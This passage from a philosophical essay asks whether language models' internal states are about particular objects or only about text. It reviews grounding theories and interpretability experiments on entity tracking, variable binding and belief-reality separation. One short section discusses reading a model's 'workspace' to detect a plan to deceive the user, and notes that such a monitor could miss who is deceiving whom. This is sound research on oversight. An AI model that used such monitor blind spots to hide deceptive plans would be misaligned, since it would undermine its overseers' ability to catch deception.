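If Koch or Grindrod is right, a model that writes "Peano taught in Bologna" has produced a false sentence about Peano, which we can check against the facts of his life. The sentence's content is determinate when the name's history and the context pick out that one man.

But none of these arguments shows that any state of the model is a belief about him. Koch assumes that models have no beliefs, so his conclusion cannot be evidence that they do. Grindrod argues that a system can use words meaningfully even if it fails the tests for meaningful mental states, because words, unlike mental states, draw on an existing system of meanings. Evans made much the same distinction between names and thoughts in people.

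*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that the chain of uses behind a name also does not explain how a model selects and combines the many things it associates with the name. The chain would be the same for a model that had memorised one sentence about Peano as for a model that could work out which claims about him were inconsistent. When Green says "Mbwa anabweka" and a dog is barking, he says something true but has no belief about the dog, because he doesn't know what he has said.

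## Whether a model's internal states concern the world or only text

To look for a state of a model that is about a particular thing, and not just a sentence about it, we have to examine the model's activations. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern, or "feature", in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that went with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* recounts that when they strengthened the feature, the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers. The researchers named the feature after the bridge, but the name doesn't establish what the feature is about. It might be about the bridge, what people believe about the bridge, or which words occur together in text. This is the depth problem again, since the causal chain runs from the bridge to the people who saw it, then to their sentences, the model's weights and finally the feature.

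The three answers differ over when the model is wrong. Suppose many texts describe the bridge collapsing because film-makers like to destroy it, though nobody believes it has collapsed. Suppose also that most people believe, and write, that it opened in 1935, when it opened in 1937. A model learns from these texts to link the bridge with both collapse and 1935.

| What the model's states are about | Link with collapse | Link with 1935 |
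|---|---|---|
| Which words occur together | accurate | accurate |
| What people believe | inaccurate | accurate |
| The bridge | inaccurate | inaccurate |

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026) that some states of language models are about the world. The paper adapts a puzzle from Stevan Harnad (1990), who imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of symbols would lead only to more strings. The same worry applies to older AI programs, which worked with symbols, and to language models, which work with vectors, or lists of numbers.

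Coelho Mollo and Millière found that people use "grounding" for five different relations:

- Referential grounding connects a representation of dogs to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to images of dogs, or other sensory representations, in the same system.
- Relational grounding connects it to other representations, such as those of pets and fur.
- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers come to mean the same thing by "dog".
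- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored facts about dogs.

Only referential grounding leads out of the dictionary. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, but connecting a word to an image leaves open what connects the image to a dog. (Words such as "and" may be an exception, since their relations to other words may be all there is to their meaning.)

On this account, which applies teleosemantics to neural networks, a state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

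1. It carries information about that thing because of a causal connection, which may be long and indirect.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information, so that carrying it is the state's function.

The first condition is easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. Text also preserves some of the world's structure. For example, the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events. But text carries information about people's beliefs and word patterns too, so all three candidates for the Golden Gate feature meet the first condition, and the second is needed to choose between them.

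Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, if a history is required, two networks with the same weights can differ in whether their states are about anything. If somebody filled an untrained network with random weights that happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two would produce the same sentences, but the untrained one's states would not be about anything, at least until it had some training of its own. If this is right, examining a model's weights and activations cannot by itself settle what its states are about.

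### Learning to predict text

In the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can sometimes give its states a function that concerns the world, though they are more tentative about this stage than about later training. The same situation can be described in many ways. For example, thousands of sentences may report the date a bridge opened. A model with limited capacity therefore predicts better if its states track the situation than if it memorises the sentences.

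People who think a model's internal states concern the world mainly cite Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on records of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its activations came to encode whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers edited the activations to change a disc's owner, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

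The experiment doesn't show whether the network's state is about the board or the text, because in Othello the moves so far determine the whole position. A state that carries information about the board carries the same information about the written record. If the scorekeeper wrote down the wrong square, the network's state would presumably follow the record and not the board. The experiment also doesn't show that the state is about a particular board. If games in Osaka and Rome had the same moves, nothing in the network would make its state about one board and not the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect prediction to be enough only in limited domains, since ordinary text is much messier than a game.

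A similar limit applies when relations among a model's states mirror relations among things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a match helps make the states about those things only if the model uses it to succeed at a task. The paper takes seriously the possibility that models trained on text do this. But suppose a model's states for three towns lie at distances in the proportion 3 : 4 : 5. Any three towns arranged in the same triangle fit equally well, even if the model uses the match to answer questions about distance, so we need the history of the towns' names to determine which three the states are about.

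Teleosemantics can also support the view that a model's internal states concern text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Ruth Millikan's version, which looks at how a system uses a state, to embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. According to Umeå University's identically titled notice of an earlier talk on this work, the algorithm is Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. One version of Word2Vec learns an embedding for each word by using it to predict which words appear nearby. The prediction succeeds when those words do appear there, and Mallory concludes that an embedding describes the contexts in which its word occurs. He compares embeddings with what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe something and direct behaviour, as a honeybee's dance does. Just as a change in the angle of the dance corresponds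 to a change in where the flowers are, a change from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in the contexts described.

On Mallory's analysis, Word2Vec's embedding for "Paris" isn't about any city. Word2Vec has the same embedding whether a text is about the capital of France or the town in Texas. A language model adjusts its numbers for a word to the context, and its later layers may use the result for more than predicting neighbouring words. Word2Vec also has no fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. So Mallory's conclusion doesn't automatically extend to a chatbot's later layers.

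*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends a conclusion of this kind to language models. It argues that after the first stage of training, their activations and features represent statistics about which words occur together. One good reason to think so is that a model that correctly predicts a false sentence does as well as if the sentence were true, whereas a frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry. If most texts wrongly date the bridge to 1935, a model whose internal state tracked the true date would make worse predictions than one whose state tracked the date in the texts. The real bridge helps explain why so many texts agree about its colour and location, but where the texts are wrong about it, this stage of training favours the texts.

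### Learning from feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Suppose judges compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the more truthful one, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the chosen answers more likely. States that help produce true answers will tend to survive this training. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. They can keep this function even when the model makes mistakes.

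Grindrod thinks it would be odd if feedback, a fairly marginal procedure, determined whether a system's states are about anything, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having states with content. A simple organism can have states about its surroundings, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any such states. This seems right, but it doesn't show that feedback ties a model's states to the world.

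*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs. This is a problem because human judges can be wrong. Suppose that judges assess answers to 1,000 questions and are mistaken about the facts in 50. A model that always matched the judges' beliefs would win approval every time, while one that always matched the facts would win it 950 times. So the training favours states that carry information about what the judges believe.

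A defender could answer that the judges were trying to reward truth and made mistakes in the 50 cases. A history lesson is still about history when the teacher marks a few answers wrongly, but that is because the teacher is trying to teach history. If the same is true of a model, its states get their function partly from people's purposes, as a fuel gauge does, and selection alone doesn't explain that function.

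Coelho Mollo and Millière don't pursue this difficulty, remarking in a footnote that traditional worries about determinate content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be fair for the question of whether a frog's state represents a speck or a fly. But whether a model's state represents the bridge or people's beliefs about it determines whether the model is itself mistaken when it repeats a common mistake about the bridge. In a later summary of their paper, they say that a good theory should explain how error is possible and distinguish content from mere correlation. A theory can't do that here without choosing between the bridge and people's beliefs about it.

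Feedback is connected even less directly to particular objects than to facts in general. Grindrod points out that teleosemantics would require models to have functions directed at particular entities in the world. Judges may have compared answers about the Golden Gate Bridge, but surely not about most of the mathematicians in the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the training emphasised accuracy.

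The best way to extend the claim is to suppose that feedback gives a model one general function, to get the facts right about whoever a question names. The history of the name determines who that is. Dretske treated the speedometer and its car in the same way. A state could then be about a particular mathematician even if training never involved her. If the state is better understood as representing the judges' beliefs, it still involves her indirectly, because those beliefs are about her.

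### Contact at second hand

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023) rejects applying teleosemantics to language models. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper answers a 2025 version of the argument.) When a frog misses a fly, the same frog that saw the fly goes hungry. With a language model, people have the contact with the world, and the model receives only a number reflecting how good they thought its text was. On this view, the model's connection to the world comes through the people who judge its text.

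Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The cells in the frog's eye are coupled to the fly, because they stop firing if we take it away. A model's states have only a causal ancestry in fire, since real fires helped cause the texts it learned from but do not control its states now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 of Earth's, so their sense of "heavy" shifts, and "outside" comes to mean a place where they would die without a suit. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until its developers train it on text the settlers have written.

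This shows that the model's states are out of date, but an outdated state can still be about its object. If Pete moves to Norway, Sam's belief that Pete is in Spain becomes false because it is still about Pete. Coupling is a plausible requirement for perceiving something, but requiring it for belief would exclude Ralph's suspicions about Ortcutt whenever the two were apart, along with everything historians believe about Caesar.

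Cojocariu thinks that even a photograph doesn't refer to the cat it shows, and that a language model is in a worse position, like a computer-generated picture of a cat that never existed. The comparison suits a model writing about a mathematician it has made up. But he also grants that the match between a model's states and the world is not accidental. When a model writes about a real person, a police artist's sketch seems a better comparison. The artist works only from what witnesses said, but the sketch is still of the man they saw, however poor the likeness.

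The point about borrowed contact is harder to answer. Children also learn about Caesar from teachers who reward answers the teachers believe. Cojocariu would reply that children meet cats and fires before they have words for them, and that language draws on this earlier contact, which a language model lacks. But this contact does more to explain how a child understands "bald" than how the child can think about Caesar in particular, whom no child has met. His objection therefore concerns properties and kinds more than individuals. It still matters for singular belief, because believing that Caesar was bald requires some grasp of baldness as well as a connection to Caesar.

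### Two cities called Paris

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee denies that models refer as people do, but thinks they may have a derivative kind of reference inherited from human language. He describes it in terms of "referential profiles". The profile of Paris is an organised set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections that together direct the word at one city. It includes having the Louvre and being the capital of France, and it excludes what is true only of Paris, Texas.

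Rhee explains how training could build such profiles. Let *h* be the list of numbers that a model has computed from the text so far, and let *e* and *b* be the list and the constant that it has learned for a possible next token *v*. The score of *v* is:

z(v) = h · e(v) + b(v)

The model turns the scores into probabilities p(v). Training then changes each score in proportion to 1 − p(v) if *v* is the token that actually came next, and to −p(v) if it is not. Suppose a text says "We drove from Dallas to Paris," and the model gives "France" a probability of 0.7, "Texas" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.1. If the next word is "Texas", the changes are proportional to +0.8 for "Texas", −0.7 for "France" and −0.1 for all the others together. After many such corrections, the numbers the model computes for "Paris" near "Dallas" will differ from those it computes near "Louvre".

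This explains well how a model can keep the two cities apart, but every correction comes from the next word in a text. If a confused writer had put the Louvre in Texas, the same rule would have pushed the scores toward that mistake, so the profile follows what people write. A profile also doesn't determine its object by itself, since it would fit a copy of Paris in Strawson's duplicate region equally well. Rhee can appeal to the causal chain he traces from the world through human practice, language and training data to the model's weights. The profile then works much like a mental file, and two mathematicians with the same name may end up sharing a profile, as the two Lucies shared a file.

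Rhee thinks experiments such as the one on the Golden Gate feature give a strong reason to credit models with reference of their own kind. He stresses that the name reaches the model as several tokens, and that the feature responds to the whole name, not only to "Golden" or "Bridge". The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes. But it can't show whether the feature represents the bridge, people's beliefs about it, or a pattern of words, because strengthening the feature would produce more text about the bridge in all three cases.

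Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the further possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. Training rewards whatever helps with prediction or approval, which may lead a model to divide up the world in unfamiliar ways. If texts nearly always mentioned two songwriters together, for example, a model might have one state for the pair and none for either alone.

### Cameras, tools and live data

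Giving a model visual input does not by itself ensure that its internal states concern the world. CLIP, for example, is trained to match pictures with their captions. Because its success depends only on making the right pairs, Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states acquire the function of representing anything beyond the pictures and captions. Connecting a model to a robot may not help either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and other software moves the robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model.

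They are more hopeful about models such as RT-2, whose developers train one network on images, instructions and robot movements together. If training preserves a state because it helps a robot pick up a can, a photograph of a can is no substitute, just as a pellet is no substitute for a fly. This weakens Cojocariu's objection that the model's standard of success belongs to somebody else. Cojocariu would still object, because he thinks grounding comes from a series of encounters that matter to the one who has them, and that adding a camera to a system trained on huge batches of data does not provide this. How training defines success also matters. If it rewards only copying movements that people recorded, whether the robot would have grasped the can matters only because people chose to record successful movements.

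Such training usually concerns kinds of objects rather than particular ones. If picking up either of two identical cans counts as success, no state acquires the function of tracking one of them. A state can acquire that function only if success depends on which object the robot brings, as when someone sends the kitchen robot back for the mug that was at the left end of the shelf.

Live data can connect a model's internal states to a particular object while the model is in use. Suppose a chatbot receives pictures from a webcam pointed at the Golden Gate Bridge and reports that the bridge is closed. When the bridge reopens, the pictures and the report change, but they would not change if an identical bridge opened elsewhere. Similarly, a chatbot connected to a weather station could stop forecasting rain if both were moved to Mars. A web search provides a weaker connection, since it usually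 returns newer text about the bridge rather than live data from it.

Even with a live connection, the state might follow only what people write about the bridge, not the bridge itself. We could test this with a case where a news page reports that the bridge is open while the webcam shows a barrier across it. A model that has learned to trust the most common text will probably report that the bridge is open. Developers could instead train it on many such conflicts and reward it according to whether cars could cross. Its states would then have been useful because they followed the bridge even when the reports were wrong, which the first stage of training could not provide.

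It may also be unclear which part of such a system has the state. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether, in an agent with tools and memory, the state belongs to the language model, a planning component, the temporary configuration of the whole system, or a process that extends over time. If the connection to the bridge depends on the webcam and on notes the agent has stored, the state about this bridge belongs to the agent and not to the language model alone. The same model connected to a webcam in another city would report on a different bridge.

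## What experiments show about how models keep individuals apart

A model that reports on two bridges has to avoid mixing them up, whatever its states are about. Researchers have tested how well models do this with famous people and places, things a text has just introduced, and objects in pictures.

In many of these experiments, researchers use labeled inputs to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about each input from the model's activations. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Similarly, a thermostat's casing warms up with the room, so we could read the temperature from the casing, although only the metal strip inside works the switch. To find out which part matters, we would have to heat the strip and the casing separately. The equivalent for a neural network is an intervention,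 in which researchers change some of the activations, or copy them from another input, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Names from the training text

"Georgia" names both a country and an American state, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" name one team. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-2 and four larger models from the Llama and Mistral families separate mentions of different things that share a name and group mentions of one thing that has several names. They used about 160,000 sentences in which each name was labelled with the person, place or organisation it stands for. These models process text only from left to right, so they entered every sentence twice and recorded the activations at the second occurrence of the name, by which point the model had processed the whole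 sentence. They then compressed each set of activations to 20 numbers and measured how closely the mentions of one thing lay together.

Suppose there are ten mentions of Joe Biden, and the cluster around their average position contains twelve mentions, nine of which refer to him. Then 75 per cent of the mentions in the cluster refer to Biden, and the cluster contains 90 per cent of his mentions. The combined score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9), or about 0.82. Confusing Biden with Obama lowers the first percentage, and scattering Biden's mentions lowers the second.

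The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names, and between 0.66 and 0.8 on things with several names. Methods that ignore the surrounding sentence did far worse on both. In one Llama model, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 eight layers later, and by then the encodings of the two Georgias had separated. This is further evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that a model has only one encoding for each name.

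These scores show that the information is available. But the compression method looks for the dimensions that best separate the labelled things, so the scores may overstate how well the models separate them. Sakata and colleagues therefore also ran an intervention in which they inserted the activations for a mention of a place, such as San Diego, into a question about whether "X" refers to San Diego or San Francisco. The model answered correctly about 74 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. How well a place's mentions clustered only weakly predicted whether the model answered correctly (correlation 0.18).

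Poor clustering may make a model's answers less consistent. When the researchers asked a model to complete "X was founded in", using different names for the same organisation, it gave its most common answer 71 per cent of the time if the names were similar and 39 per cent if they were very different. The model is a little like Ralph, who gives different answers about Ortcutt depending on which of his two mental files we ask about.

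A model may also confuse Biden with somebody who isn't in the data, and the score won't reflect that. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) avoids this problem by matching each of 601 pairs of names for one person with a different person, chosen for having a similar occupation and country, so the data always include someone the model might easily confuse with the named person.

The two Georgias appear in very different contexts, so a model could separate them by topic alone. People who share a name and have similar lives are harder to tell apart. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on people from the history of the Mongol world, whom the sources record in several languages and scripts. Five of the items paired two different people whose names look identical. Given only the names, every model failed on all five, as expected, since identical names give no sign that there are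 two people. The models did much better when they also had evidence from historical sources, such as dates, relatives and political circumstances that could not all belong to one person. The only remaining failure was a case in which a model declined to decide.

A historian would separate the namesakes in the same way, but this method works only if the records conflict. If two mathematicians shared a name and their recorded lives were compatible, the models would presumably merge them, as the bank merged the two Lucies.

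### Things that a text introduces

A text can also introduce things that the model has never come across: "Box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries." To say what colour the fruit in box B is, the model has to bind the banana, and not the apple, to box B. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, summarise how language models do this:

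1. In the middle layers, the activations for each box come to include an index for its place in the order of mention. The index for "second" is the same whatever the box is called and whatever it contains. The fruits have a matching order.
2. The question mentions box B, which has the index for "second".
3. This index passes to the last token of the question, where the model is about to produce its answer.
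4. There the model uses the index to retrieve the second fruit, the banana, and its colour, yellow.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt discovered indices like these in 2023, in models that are now several generations old. On their account, the index is simply added to the rest of the activation:

activation for "apple" ≈ content (apple) + index (first)

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, report that changing these indices makes a model systematically attach properties to the wrong owners. For example, if a text says that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Tokyo, swapping the indices of the two cities should make the model answer that Alice lives in Tokyo. So the model uses the indices, which a probe alone could not show.

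Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that models combine at least three ways of binding, in a mixture that varies with the context. Binding by order works best for things mentioned near the beginning or end of a text.

Binding by order can distinguish boxes that a description might not. If boxes A and B were both red and made of cardboard, the model could still keep them apart as first and second. But the model uses the same two indices for every text that mentions two boxes, so the index for "second" doesn't belong to one particular box, just as the word "you" doesn't belong to one particular person.

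### When the contents change

A belief about an object has to be updated when the object moves. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of what was in seven boxes, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. They then asked what was in one of the boxes.

CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights, seems to work out the contents of a box only when somebody asks about it, instead of keeping a record of every box and updating it after each instruction. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before the answer. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 12 per cent. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would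 give 50 per cent.

The model works out which object is in a box using four groups of attention heads, which are components that move information from one token to another. The first group links each object to its box number in the sentence that mentions both. When the question repeats a box number, the second group finds the earlier mention and collects the object's position in the text. The third passes that position to the end of the question, and the fourth copies the object's name from that position into the answer.

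When an object is removed, the model instead attaches a sort of tag to it that makes its name less likely in the answer. Probes detected this tag both at the object's name and at the number of the box. When the researchers erased it at the object's name, the model went back to listing the object. Erasing it at the box number made no difference, so the model wasn't using the information there about which box the object had left.

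This suggested that removing an object from one box might remove it from all of them. In the original test the mistake wouldn't show, because no object was ever in two boxes. The researchers wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations where it would show:

| Situation | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama 13B | Object wrongly missing, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text says to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it; another box does | 84% | 49% |
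| There is a pill in each of two boxes, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The pill case is the most relevant to singular belief. The model should represent that this pill is gone and that one is still there, but its tag is attached to "pill" in general. In about three-quarters of the failures, erasing the tag made the missing pill reappear in the answer. The larger model made fewer mistakes, and newer ones may make fewer still. But a model can score perfectly on a test with only one object of each kind without representing any particular object, so tests of this ability need duplicates.

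### What Anna believes and what is true

A reader has to keep people's beliefs about an object apart from the facts about it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with 7 billion weights or more could give both the colour Anna believes the cup is and its actual colour. The researchers varied the order of the two statements so that models could not succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned.

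They then looked for small sets of directions in the activations that controlled the answer. When the researchers trained one set to change answers about Anna's belief, it changed answers about reality 87 to 95 per cent as effectively. So this set stores the colour without marking whether it is the object's real colour or the one Anna believes it to be. A second set, at the end of the question, selects which of these colours the model gives as its answer. When the researchers copied this part of the activations from a text about a different object of a different colour, the answer always switched between the colour Anna believed and the real one, and never to the colour in the other text.

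The same experiment also shows how a probe can mislead. At the word for the colour, a probe could identify with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the statement about Anna or the one about reality. But the intervention shows that the model selects between belief and reality later, when the question arrives, so the probe result alone would wrongly suggest that the model already keeps them apart at the colour word.

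A companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that much the same machinery handles a cup's colour in a painting, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. Some of its texts described two objects, a cup and a bowl, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. The direction that marks "in the painting" for the cup also worked for the bowl, so it marks the context and not the object. Colours were less clearly bound to objects. When the text mentioned the cup again, probes could read the bowl's colours there nearly as well as the cup's, with a difference of 7 to 9 percentage points. The difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler, but one of the models could still answer 85 per cent of the questions about which object had which colour. Like CodeLlama with its boxes, it apparently looks back at the text when needed,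 whereas a person with a mental file would have the information stored under the cup.

Another experiment in the paper tested whether a model reasons with the same state that it reports. The text gave a rule that blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown things go to Ben. In one small model, changing one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported and never changed who got the object. Changing another set always changed who got the object, and changed the reported colour about a third of the time. The split was weaker in a second model. If a belief is supposed to be a single state that guides both what a thinker says and what it infers, nothing in the first model quite fits that description.

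Neither paper claims to have found beliefs in the models themselves. Both study how a model represents a belief that the text attributes to Anna. They also leave open whether the model represents that belief as being about the same cup that is really red. We could test this with a case like Ralph's, in which Anna comes across one cup under two descriptions without realising it is the same cup.

### Who treated whom

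"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words, but they can't both describe the same event. A state that represented the doctor, the nurse and treating, but not who treated whom, would have no definite truth condition. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for information about who did what in three open models, the largest of which have 27 billion weights.

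They were mainly interested in a small part of the activations called the workspace. Wes Gurnee and colleagues had shown in July 2026 how to translate the workspace into words, and researchers hope to use this to detect, for example, a plan to deceive the user before the model writes anything. A monitor of this kind would need to tell whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

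A probe on the full activations at the end of a sentence correctly identified who had treated whom 98 to 99 per cent of the time. It was right 57 to 59 per cent of the time on the workspace alone, slightly less often than on an equally large, randomly chosen part of the activations. The information about roles was almost entirely outside the workspace.

Even the near-perfect score needs careful interpretation, because the probe had mostly learned something about particular pairs of words rather than a general code for the person who acts. The researchers trained it on pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, then tested it on a new pair, driver and passenger. It was right only 28 per cent of the time at the end of the sentence, which is much worse than guessing, and about 60 per cent of the time at the person's name.

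Pushing the activations along a direction associated with acting changed two models' answers about who had acted, but it affected binding no more than pushing along a direction for somebody who wasn't in the sentence. The edits may just have been too weak, since a separate check on their strength failed in all three models. In the third experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active parts of the workspace. This reduced one model's accuracy about roles from 99 to 74 per cent, while removing random parts had almost no effect. The other two models showed no such specific damage. The workspace therefore matters for binding in at least one model, but a monitor that reads only the workspace could still miss who is deceiving whom.

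### Objects in pictures

A vision transformer divides a picture into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Nothing in this design groups the patches into objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. In the best network, the probe was right for 90.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". In a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, it was right for only 76.3 per cent, so the ability depends on how the network is trained.

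Li and colleagues then used a picture of two identical red cars, another red car of a different make and a red boat. In the middle layers of the network, the probe could tell the two identical cars apart, but in the later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. A system that used only the last layers could therefore confuse the individual cars. Randomly shuffling the part of the activations that the probe relied on made the network worse at outlining individual objects (its score fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent). This suggests that the network uses the information, although they do not claim to have established a causal link.

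In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) investigated how such networks tell which patches belong together. They used pictures of pairs of identical blobs, and versions of the same pictures with the patches rotated or rearranged so that the outlines no longer joined up. Probes usually did better on the intact blobs, so a continuous outline helps, but it isn't the only clue, because they also did much better than chance on the scrambled ones. Disabling the five attention heads most sensitive to continuous outlines often hurt the probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Unlike an infant watching a ball pass behind a screen, a network given a single picture has no path to follow over time.

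Models that process both pictures and text use an object's position as an index to its features. Assouel and colleagues showed one such model, Qwen2-VL, a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them. Just before the model described the missing shape, its middle layers represented where the shape was, and later layers represented what it looked like. To test whether the model uses the location, they swapped the position indices of two objects and asked for the colour of one. The model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

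Many of the model's mistakes come from weak indices. In a grid of 16 objects, its accuracy was 79 per cent when the objects looked distinctive, but 59 per cent when many of them shared colours and shapes. When the researchers replaced the index in the harder pictures with an average taken from the easier ones, accuracy rose to 70 per cent. So the model is worse at locating an object when others look like it, even though an object's position doesn't depend on its appearance.

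Cui and colleagues traced these indices to the part of the model that processes the picture before the language model receives it. The information is in both the patches that show the object and a strip of background beside it. Swapping the patches of two squares did not reliably change the model's answers, but swapping them along with their strips did. Strengthening the position information corrected 40 per cent of one model's mistakes about everyday photographs and 54 per cent of another's, while random changes of the same kind corrected 10 and 13 per cent. The index therefore marks a region of the picture more than it marks an object. This hardly matters for a still photograph, but an object that moves will have a new index.

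Following an object through a change is harder. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 112 models on frames from videos in which, for example, somebody poured water into a different glass or spread out a row of coins. The models had to say whether the amount stayed the same. They scored between about 20 and 69 per cent, with most only a little above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, whereas people scored 98 per cent. In a matching set of videos the amount did change, and models that did better on the first set tended to do worse on the second. Most models got both videos of a pair right less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent (⅓ × ⅓) for guessing. Many of them seem biased towards answering "the same".

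These results date from March 2026, and later models may do better. They also provide little evidence about how models keep individuals apart. A model could track the water from one glass to the other and still get the amount wrong, or get the amount right without representing the water in the two glasses as the same.

### From an index to a thing in the world

Even a perfect index does not determine which thing in the world a state is about, just as nothing inside the improved thermostat tied it to Room 12 rather than Room 14. A model's activations depend only on its weights and input, so identical photographs of two kitchens produce identical activations. The model can distinguish the left mug from the right one in either photograph, but no probe or intervention could reveal which kitchen the mugs are in.

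The clusters for familiar names have a similar limit. Sakata and colleagues interpret their results as a match between the structure of a model's activations and the structure of the world, because mentions in the same cluster tend to refer to the same person. But this match concerns only which mentions are grouped together, so the permutation argument applies, and the match would hold equally well if we paired the clusters with different people. We pair one cluster with Biden because the people who labelled the sentences did so, and because the people who wrote them were writing about Biden.

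Keeping individuals apart still matters for determinate content, because a model that conflates two mathematicians may have no state about either one in particular.

For objects that move, a direct test would be to film somebody swapping two identical mugs and then ask a model which one was originally on the left. A model that relied only on position would pick the mug now on the left, while one that followed the movement would pick the other. Because the mugs are identical, a model that didn't follow the movement could get the answer right only by luck.

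## When it is right to say that a system believes something about a particular thing

A name that a model picks up from its training text may refer to somebody even if the model has no beliefs. But models can also make up names. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and list some facts. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be about Robespierre. Nobody had called Robespierre that before, so no chain of earlier uses connects the name to him.

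In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so the training text can't contain names for them. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

Names that a language model invents are a problem for the view that the model, like a library or a photocopier, only passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view for ordinary output. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, they hold that a photocopy keeps the meaning of its original. They extend this to new sentences made of words from people's writing, provided that the model reliably preserves what makes sentences intelligible. (A model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.) This account doesn't cover an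 invented name, because the name has no original to inherit its meaning from.

Perhaps the intentions of some person make up for this. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who gave feedback in training. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and they could probably do the naming task.
- The developers. A precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's invented names referred.
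- The user. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a program that generates random prompts had hit on the request by accident.
- The reader. Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rains. English speakers could learn about the weather from the frogs, but the frogs would not be using an English word.

They think the reader is the most promising of the four. The objection about the two teams is weaker than they suggest, because teleosemantics already implies that two networks with the same weights can have states about different things.

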